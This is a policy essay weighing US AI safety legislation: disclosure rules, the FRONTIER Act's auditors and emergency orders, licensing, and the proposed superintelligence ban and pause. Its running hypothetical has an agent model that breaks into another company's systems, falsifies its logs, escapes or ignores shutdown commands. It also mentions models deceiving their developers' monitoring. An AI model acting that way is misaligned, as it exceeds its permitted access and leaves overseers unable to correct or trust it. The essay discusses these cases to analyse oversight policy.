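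Some lawmakers also think existing law isn't enough. Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would combine transparency reports with a right to sue developers for defective design or failure to warn (Office of Senator Blackburn, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*). A House Democrat released a draft in October that would make it easier for people to sue AI developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Senate negotiators have considered a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

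Whatever the standard of liability, victims can't sue until they know who harmed them. The payroll company might discover the break-in without learning that Alder's model was responsible, since SB 53 doesn't require Alder to tell the company. Ball's draft would require Alder to state in its framework whom it notifies after an incident, but Alder could leave victims off the list. If lawsuits are to supply the penalty, a disclosure law should require developers to notify anyone their models have harmed.

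## The case for adding audits and the power to stop a model

Under a disclosure law, nobody outside Alder has to check whether its safety report is true or whether the safeguards it describes would work. Even if the report reveals a serious danger, no official can make Alder stop. People who want a stronger law would therefore send in outside auditors and let the government suspend a model.

Audits are the less controversial addition. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both support them, according to Saxena. But the industry is not united, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports complaints about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June discussion draft. The power to stop a model has some business support too. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project,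 a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

The main federal attempt to add audits and the power to stop a model is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that reworks part of the June draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Obernolte and Trahan. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it would override so many state laws. When the sponsors introduced the revised bill in July, he called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to Capitol Releases.

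### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The July bill sorts developers into three tiers, each adding to the duties of the tiers below it. The financial tests cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each release; report critical safety incidents |
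| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; send summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed body to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

A developer that hid a critical safety incident could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation. This would include start-ups with no revenue, which SB 53 exempts from fines. But because they have no revenue, these start-ups would still not need a framework or an audit, however much they spent.

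The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds as technology changes, but it couldn't lower them. Raising them makes sense if 10^26 operations becomes an ordinary amount of training. But if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power than that, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

The bill would reveal more warning signs than SB 53 does. It treats any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, and the theft of a model's weights would count too. Alder would therefore have to report its model's break-in at the payroll company to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, whether or not the model falsified its logs. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, but objects that the government could still act only on large events.

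The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so Alder would be the first to judge whether an incident qualifies. An employee who disagreed could report the incident through a confidential channel open to any member of the public, but the bill doesn't protect that employee from being fired for it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists employee whistleblower protections in the June draft. They may have been lost when the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills for different committees. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the July version for giving whistleblowers no way to report a company that breaks the law.

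### Checking that developers keep their promises

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor could read unredacted documents, question staff and inspect computer systems. If Alder had promised that biologists would test every model but skipped the tests for one, the auditor would have to report the lapse and Alder's explanation. Alder would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

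An audit makes it much riskier for Alder to lie about what it did. But the auditor checks only whether Alder kept its own promises. Audits may therefore strengthen the incentive to write a vague framework, because a broken promise is more likely to be discovered.

To counter this, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks, but it is unclear how demanding these could be. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the Under Secretary's power to write rules as "narrow", so a company might, for instance, challenge a rule that required outside biologists in court. The Under Secretary would also receive the full text of any document a developer redacts, which would make improper redactions easier to catch.

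### Judging whether the promises are good enough

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a government-licensed private body. The organization would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for models that only the company's own staff use. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it learned something that overturned an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

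The verifier would have to decide whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. So a company could no longer satisfy the law by honestly describing poor precautions. But to judge this, the verifier would need some idea of the probabilities.

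Suppose Alder has grown into the top tier and expects a new model to bring $100 billion in benefits. Suppose also that we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million. A 1-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone then has an expected cost of $80 billion, so the model passes, but at 1 in 10,000 the expected cost is $800 billion and it fails. The verifier would have to tell these two chances apart, which nobody can do if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The risk of smaller catastrophes is somewhat easier to judge. Experts can at least test how much a model helps an amateur with a pathogen and compare the result with what the amateur could learn elsewhere.

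The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, so Alder might try to include its own profits. Because the test weighs benefits against the remaining risk, a very useful model could pass even if Alder had skipped a cheap precaution that would have halved the danger. A court hearing a negligence case would ask about that precaution, and Congress could add the same question to the bill. It would be easier to answer than whether the model is worth its risk to humanity, because a verifier can often tell that a precaution helps without knowing the overall risk.

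### From a bad assessment to an emergency order

If the verifier finds a weakness, its report goes to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time. Alder has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether that is enough. The Attorney General can seek fines if Alder fails to reply. But no provision directly requires Alder to carry out the verifier's recommendations or withdraw a model that fails the test. The Commerce Department might be able to add such a requirement, because the bill directs it to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase appears among the rules for verifiers.

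The verifier's strongest response is a referral to the Secretary of Commerce, which it must make within 72 hours of concluding that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power covers all frontier developers, not only very large ones, and the Secretary can use it without a referral.

How soon the bill would allow a model to be stopped depends on what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Under a literal reading, the risk has to be present but the disaster doesn't have to be close, so a model that could help a terrorist make a weapon two years from now would qualify. A judge might well reject that reading because it makes the word "imminent"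 almost redundant. If the disaster itself has to be near, a model could fail its safety assessment badly and stay on the market until the danger became urgent.

The procedure has two stages, a provisional order and a final one. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, and it takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there is no time. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Alder has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both sides used all their time, the Secretary would decide on day 40 and have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired.

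A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with new findings based on the facts at the time. Alder can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. It also covers modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Anyone bound by an order who breaks it faces a fine of up to $10 million a day, nearly twice the average daily revenue of Alder, which takes in $2 billion a year. A person who breaks an order deliberately could go to prison for up to 10 years.

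Courts could lift a provisional order only in a constitutional challenge to the law itself. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company for political reasons could therefore shut down its best model for several weeks. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing but would also decide the outcome, so the company could not count on a neutral judge at that stage. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days, which might discourage abuse but would not restore the company's lost sales.

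The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That would make it harder for officials to stop a release by informal pressure. It might have affected the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, if officials had justified them as a response to such a risk. A company worried about arbitrary treatment might therefore prefer the FRONTIER Act to no statute.

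Trahan revised the bill in November. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement. These audits would cover work that developers do well before release.

### Who should decide to stop a model

Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026 and has drafted its own bill. The company proposes requiring the Commerce Department to ask a judge for an order halting a model. This protects companies better than the FRONTIER Act does, because the official who wants the order could not also impose it. Whether it would be slower depends mostly on the procedure. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and in urgent cases before hearing the other side. A judge with no technical staff might still hesitate to stop a model worth billions of dollars when experts dispute the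 evidence.

The SAFE AI Act, which three House members have so far released only as an outline, relies more on the government. It would place federal evaluators in developers' offices, where they might notice a problem months before a private verifier's next report. Developers could not choose or replace these evaluators. But the government would have to recruit people whom the companies can pay far more, and write standards that nobody yet knows how to write.

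EU law goes further than any American law. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Formally the Commission only requests these steps, but it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alder, 3% would be $60 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

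The Commission doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, so it could act against a model that had failed an assessment but posed no immediate danger. But its power to withdraw a model applies to the European market, so it could not easily stop an American company from using a dangerous model in its own laboratory. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to stop such use.

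Illinois's annual audits come with no comparable power to stop a model. From 2028, an auditor who discovered that Alder was about to release a dangerous model could report it, but would have to rely on Alder or someone else to act on the report.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay both their compliance auditors and their verifiers. The bill bars compliance auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars developers from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. But an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

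A randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment, a two-year trial at 473 factories that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's environmental regulator. About half the factories stayed in the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

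Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The reforms made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. However, the regulator could already punish polluters, and the same audits might have achieved less without that threat.

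The trial tested the reforms together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random. Still, the FRONTIER Act includes only some of those reforms. It lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as the engineers repeated measurements in Gujarat, but doesn't require it. Congress could make these checks routine, have the Commerce Department assign verifiers, and pay them from a fund that developers finance.

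The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence. If a verifier approves a model that turns out to have inadequate safeguards, the Commerce Department must revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, argues that competing verifiers would keep improving their methods, and that the government could remove any whose work proved unreliable.

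Competition could also make verifiers less strict, because developers would choose among them. Very few companies would qualify for the top tier, so a verifier that lost one client might lose much of its income. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the AI industry.

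### Judging safety without agreed tests

Engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's report by measuring a chimney's emissions, but no equivalent measurement exists for a frontier model's safety. Even an honest verifier might test a model for weeks and miss dangerous behaviour that appears only in situations nobody thought to test.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law includes outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the blueprint because its most important requirements, including audits and evaluations of severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this problem by letting each verifier propose its own tests and ways to update them. That is sensible if the science is changing quickly, but two verifiers using different tests could reach opposite conclusions about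 the same model, and a developer would then have a strong incentive to hire the more optimistic one.

The bill also makes the first licence hard to grant, because the Commerce Department must find that a verifier's plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. If officials took that literally, they might license nobody. Developers would then never have to hire a verifier, since that duty starts only after the department has licensed one that can take on the work. More likely, officials would accept the best plan available. That would still be useful, but a verifier's approval would not prove that a model is safe.

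Compliance audits don't have this problem, because checking whether Alder hired the biologists it promised requires access and competence but no new science. They can begin while researchers are still working out how to judge adequacy. An auditor can also check whether a company stores its model weights securely and whether its test computers are cut off from the internet. A failure in either could be dangerous whatever the model's abilities.

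People also disagree about who has the expertise to test models. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He wants the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. Clearances matter most for weapons, because officials can't discuss classified information about pathogens or nuclear devices with testers who lack them.

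The Commerce Department may not have the capacity either. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, notes that a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the Under Secretary's position. Within 180 days, this official would have to write minimum requirements for frameworks, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for which changes to a model or framework are significant. The bill allows registration fees only to cover the cost of running the register, so Congress would have to fund the rest of the work separately.

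### Whether an order could come in time

If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, large developers would have until March 2028 to hire their first compliance auditors. The verifiers would come later. If the Commerce Department met its August 2027 deadline for licensing rules and licensed the first verifier in January 2028, very large developers would have until January 2029 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until that summer. The Secretary could use the emergency power without waiting for any of this, but for the first two years would have to do so without the assessments meant to inform it.

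Even after the system was running, a report every six months could be too slow if AI research accelerated sharply. At ten times today's pace, six months would bring about five years of progress. A verifier would have to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding was out of date, but it would have to notice the change first. The bill gives verifiers continuing access to the company's systems and staff, which would probably matter more than the regular reports.

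An emergency order is most useful when a danger becomes clear before the damage starts. If a test in May shows that Alder's model can help an amateur make a pathogen, the Secretary could block the planned October release until Alder improves its safeguards. The Secretary could also suspend internal use if Alder's agents kept altering their logs. In each case the model is still on computers that Alder controls, and a delay of a few days probably wouldn't be fatal.

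An order would do much less once a model had escaped or Alder had let people download it. It would bind Alder, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them to evade it, but it could not erase copies on thousands of other computers. An agent that can break into another company in an afternoon could spread for days before a 72-hour deadline for reporting the incident. Officials would then have to track down the copies and help victims defend themselves.

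The power to stop a model could also make companies less willing to report bad news. Under a pure disclosure law, Alder risks embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit if it admits it lost control of a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same admission might lead the Secretary to shut the model down, so Alder's lawyers would have more reason to call the episode a software fault. Auditors with access to the records could catch some of this mislabeling. Auditors would be much less help in the first few hours of an escape, when Alder would have to rely on the precautions it took before it switched the model on.

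## The case for requiring permission or banning the most advanced systems

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could carry on until the Secretary of Commerce found an imminent danger. People who want licences or bans would instead make a developer show that its system was safe enough before going ahead. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Alder's tests find no sign that its next model would resist being shut down, but its researchers doubt that the tests would catch it. Alder could probably release the model under the FRONTIER Act, since nobody has found a danger, but it would have to wait under a strict licensing law.

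The reasons for putting the burden on the developer are much the same as for drug companies. Alder chose to create the risk, earns the revenue, and knows more about the model than anyone else. If it can't make its case, the world goes without one new model. Casar, who sponsors the House bill to ban superintelligence, says that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

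Most products can be sold without prior approval. Governments require it only for things that can do great harm, so the argument for requiring it for AI covers only systems that could plausibly do such harm, and its supporters have to say which ones those are. Some supporters want licences, some want development to halt until certain conditions are met, and others want the whole industry to agree to slow down.

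### Why publication may come too late

If Alder reports that its model ignores shutdown commands, the report doesn't fix the model. Reports are useful for dangers that people know how to reduce. Engineers know how to secure model weights, for example, so an embarrassing report about weak security might lead Alder to improve it. But if nobody knows how to make a model obey shutdown commands, the only reliable precaution is not to build or run it, and a disclosure law leaves that choice to Alder.

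A model may also do harm long before its release, because developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks on computers and rewarding success. A transparency report due at release would have come months too late for the attack on Hugging Face, and a quarterly summary of internal risks might also have been too late. A misaligned model could do damage without ever being released if a company used it to help build the next one.

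This is a strong criticism of regulating through disclosure alone, but a weaker one of disclosure as a first step, because people who want a ban also rely on what companies reveal. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they justified it partly with cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that their AI broke into other companies' systems (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

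### Licences to train or release a model

The AI industry once promoted licensing. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a licensing system that September. Their milder 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have required developers to take part in government tests before deployment, but would not have required their models to pass. It covered systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Secretary of Energy could change that definition only with Congress's approval, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills.

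The 2026 proposals go further. The Sanders and Casar bill is best known for its ban, but like Schiff's MONITOR Act, it would also set up a licensing system. Its system would cover advanced models that fall short of superintelligence. A company would have to submit a plan to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

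If developers needed a licence only to release a model, officials could test the finished product, but developers could still use it internally without a licence. A licence to train would come before any internal use, but officials would have no model to test and could judge only the developer's plans, its security, and how its previous models behaved. Congress could partly avoid this problem by licensing in stages. Alder might have permission to train up to a certain amount of compute, then have to stop and test the partly trained model before asking to continue.

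At every stage, officials would still need a way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. In a 2024 law review essay, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues argue that licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing all face the same practical problems: deciding which agency is in charge, keeping the rules from covering too many systems, and choosing standards when experts don't agree on how to measure qualities such as safety.

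So their analysis is hardly an endorsement of disclosure. But a bad standard does more damage in a licensing system. If Congress only makes developers publish the results of a poor test, people get a misleading report, but if a licence depends on that test, officials will approve dangerous models and block safe ones. Suppose one model in a hundred is dangerous, and a test catches nine in ten of the dangerous models but wrongly fails one in ten of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 applications, officials would refuse 99 safe models and still license one dangerous one. That many refusals may be excessive for preventing cyberattacks, but if the danger is extinction, even one mistaken approval is unacceptable.

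Supporters can reply that the absence of a good test counts against the applicant. If Alder can't show that a model is safe, it hasn't met its burden of proof, even if nobody else could meet it either. This is consistent, but it means a licensing law with a demanding standard would ban such models until the science improves. A lenient standard would make the law little more than a register. Legislators who vote for "licensing" may therefore have very different policies in mind.

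A more workable licence would depend on precautions that officials can check. For instance, they could refuse permission to train a model on computers with an open internet connection, without first agreeing on how likely the model is to escape. Such a rule would not prove the model safe, but it would have been relevant to what happened in July.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. People who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing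 nuclear weapons.

The sponsors narrowed the definition before introducing the bill. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many existing chatbots would arguably have met that test. The new wording is better, but it doesn't specify which humans a system should be compared with. A model that outperforms the average person in law, medicine and chemistry may do worse than a specialist in each field, and it would count as a superintelligence only if the standard is the average person.

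The bill also restricts AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Crowell & Moring present other traits, such as speeding up AI research, as the bill's definition of superintelligence, but those traits seem to belong here. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these characteristics by the sponsors' own account. This is correct, since the sponsors say that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI.

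They could answer that they intend this result, since they want the new department to supervise the removal of such abilities. That answer is reasonable for weapons but poor for deception, because any model that can write a convincing villain can also write a lie. Congress could fix this by setting a threshold, such as whether a model can deceive its developer's monitoring in realistic tests. It might then need the kind of test that licensing lacks too.

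The pause would apply to advanced systems, generally those trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Taken literally, this would stop Alder from retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault, though the sponsors presumably don't intend that.

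What would end the pause is as important as what it covers. Earlier calls for a halt chose different conditions.

| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
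| Sanders's data centre bill, March 2026 | Construction of new AI data centres | When Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers |
| Pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Training and modification of advanced AI | When the new department is fully staffed and has written the required safety rules |

A fixed date is easy to enforce, but it would arrive whether or not anyone had made AI safer. Scientific consensus is much more closely tied to safety, but someone would have to decide when it exists, and AI researchers disagree so widely about the risk that it might never form. The Sanders and Casar condition is easier to verify, but meeting it would only show that the government had hired people and written rules. The president would choose the department's secretary, and Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence".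 His appointee could write weak rules quickly and end the pause. Opponents of AI in Congress could instead prolong it for years by refusing to fund the department.

The permanent ban has no such condition. Even if researchers learned how to keep a superintelligence under control, Congress would have to change the law before anyone could build one.

Some people in the AI industry support Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also wants Congress to act on superintelligence, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". Rep. Yassamin Ansari,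 an Arizona Democrat, wants her party to put the pause and the ban at the top of its agenda on the first day of the new Congress, though Trump would almost certainly veto them.

Other Democrats want to ban a process rather than a level of intelligence. Rep. Ro Khanna of California plans a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until a list of federal safeguards is in place, according to Crowell & Moring. Sen.-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan also wants to ban recursive self-improvement. This approach avoids the question of which humans a model must exceed, but lawmakers would still have to define the process. Common Dreams describes it as AI building better versions of itself "without human input". If a law used that wording, a company could avoid the ban by having one engineer approve changes that she has no time to read.

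### Halting development everywhere

The most detailed plan for a worldwide halt comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. Their 2025 report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor smaller ones. Because the governments would not trust one another, they would track advanced AI chips and keep large collections of them in facilities that inspectors could visit. Ordinary use of existing AI could continue.

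The plan also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. This is its most intrusive part, but without it a limit on compute would become less effective as training methods improved. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today, and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. After two years it would take about 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and after three years about 3.7 × 10^24, below it. The bill would have the new department adjust its threshold every year, which helps only if officials notice the improvements in time. The institute's researchers would rather prevent the improvements, though inspectors would find research much harder to detect than a data centre.

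Verification is even harder if only one country stops. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and use export controls, but the pause could start before they were in place. If Chinese developers are six months behind, a two-year pause could leave them well ahead.

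How bad that would be depends on whether anyone can control the result. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He may be right if superintelligence stays under its owner's control, and an American halt could then hand China enormous power. But if nobody can control it, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else. The race would then give both governments a reason to negotiate, though each would also have to believe that the other saw it this way.

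Sanders thinks the two countries can agree to a halt on AI, and points to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The treaty shows that hostile governments can agree to inspections, but it is a less encouraging precedent for giving up something valuable, because it removed missiles that neither side could sell. A halt on AI would deprive both countries of new products and perhaps new medicines. Chips are also much harder to count than missiles.

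### Slowing every company together

Several AI company leaders have said they would accept a slower pace, which would restrict their companies less than a halt. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies would join it, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Under these conditions, both could continue for as long as anyone else did.

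Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Then the companies would coordinate their pace, and finally governments would cooperate across borders. The order makes sense because no company can trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can see what the rival is doing. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were less optimistic about how soon that could happen because they thought the world still lacked the tools.

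A week before the essay, Wiener, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores and Illinois Representative Daniel Didech had asked the companies for something similar. They called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, which the companies would negotiate together and third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they did not want the framework to replace laws, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The three legislators wrote the main American disclosure laws, in California, New York and Illinois, and they don't think disclosure is enough for what happened in July.

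Such a pact has two practical problems. The first is deciding what to slow. If the companies agreed to limit only training compute, they could put their money into better methods and advance nearly as fast. A limit on the share of their research done by AI would address the danger more directly, but the companies currently measure that share themselves. The second is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. Congress could exempt the pact and require government supervision so that the companies couldn't use it to keep prices high or shut out newcomers.

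Delay reduces the risk only if people use the time. Two extra years might let researchers learn to supervise agents reliably, or let Congress pass a law. If neither happened, the companies would reach the same point two years later with no better idea of what to do.

### Who would control the controller

A department that can refuse a licence, disable a model and put a company out of business would be among the most powerful agencies in Washington. Officials could threaten to refuse a licence unless a developer changed how its models discuss politics. They could also approve a favoured company and leave its rivals waiting, giving that company a government-protected monopoly over a technology that might be worth trillions of dollars. People who fear that AI will concentrate power have good reason to worry about such a department.

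Supporters of licensing can point out that the government already uses much of this power informally. The White House reportedly decides who gets early access to new models, under a framework it hasn't published. A statute could give companies more protection than they have now by requiring public criteria, written reasons and a right to appeal to a court. Congress could also give the power to a commission with members from both parties. A president would find the commission harder to direct than the cabinet secretary in the Sanders and Casar bill, though presidents have fought for the right to dismiss such commissioners.

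Deadlines would stop officials from blocking a company by never answering. But if a missed deadline meant automatic approval, an agency with too few experts would end up approving models it had not had time to understand.

A ban leaves less room for favouritism than licensing, because nobody gets a licence. But this is true only if the ban also binds the government. If Congress exempted the military, the ban would leave only the Pentagon and its contractors in the race to superintelligence.

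## Whether compulsory disclosure changes what companies do

Supporters of a disclosure law expect companies to behave better once they must publish what they know, and people who want licences or bans mostly doubt it. It is too early to tell who is right from AI disclosure laws, since California's took effect only in January 2026. But American governments have required restaurants, mines, water suppliers, hospitals and chemical plants to disclose their records for decades, and economists have tried to measure the effects.

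Most of these studies compare the change at organisations that had to disclose with the change over the same period at similar ones that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the requirement.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county ordered restaurants to post their latest hygiene inspection grade in the window. Inspectors had visited for years, but diners had never seen the results in this form.

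Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used records from 13,544 restaurants to estimate that requiring Los Angeles restaurants to display hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which fell by 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California.

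Nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades, and somebody cited the finding on illness in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified. Their paper, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that the finding was probably wrong. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades arrived, and that cases were already falling by 1998. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect". They also corrected an assumption that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. With Southern California as the comparison, this correction reduced the estimated fall from about 24% to roughly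 zero.

In a reply with the same main title, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that there was a decline relative to the rest of the state. They accepted that it was not statistically significant when compared with Southern California alone, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why hospital admissions began falling several years before the rule.

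Ho and colleagues did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue. But the fall in illness was Jin and Leslie's main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, and the higher scores are harder to interpret without it. Ho also found, in other research, grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project. The evidence that grades made anyone safer is much weaker than the evidence that restaurants wanted better ones.

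### Mines, workplaces and tap water

The evidence from mining is stronger. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, has required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety citations in their financial reports. If inspectors find an imminent danger, the owner must tell investors within four business days. The mine regulator already published this information on its website, so the law changed only where it appeared.

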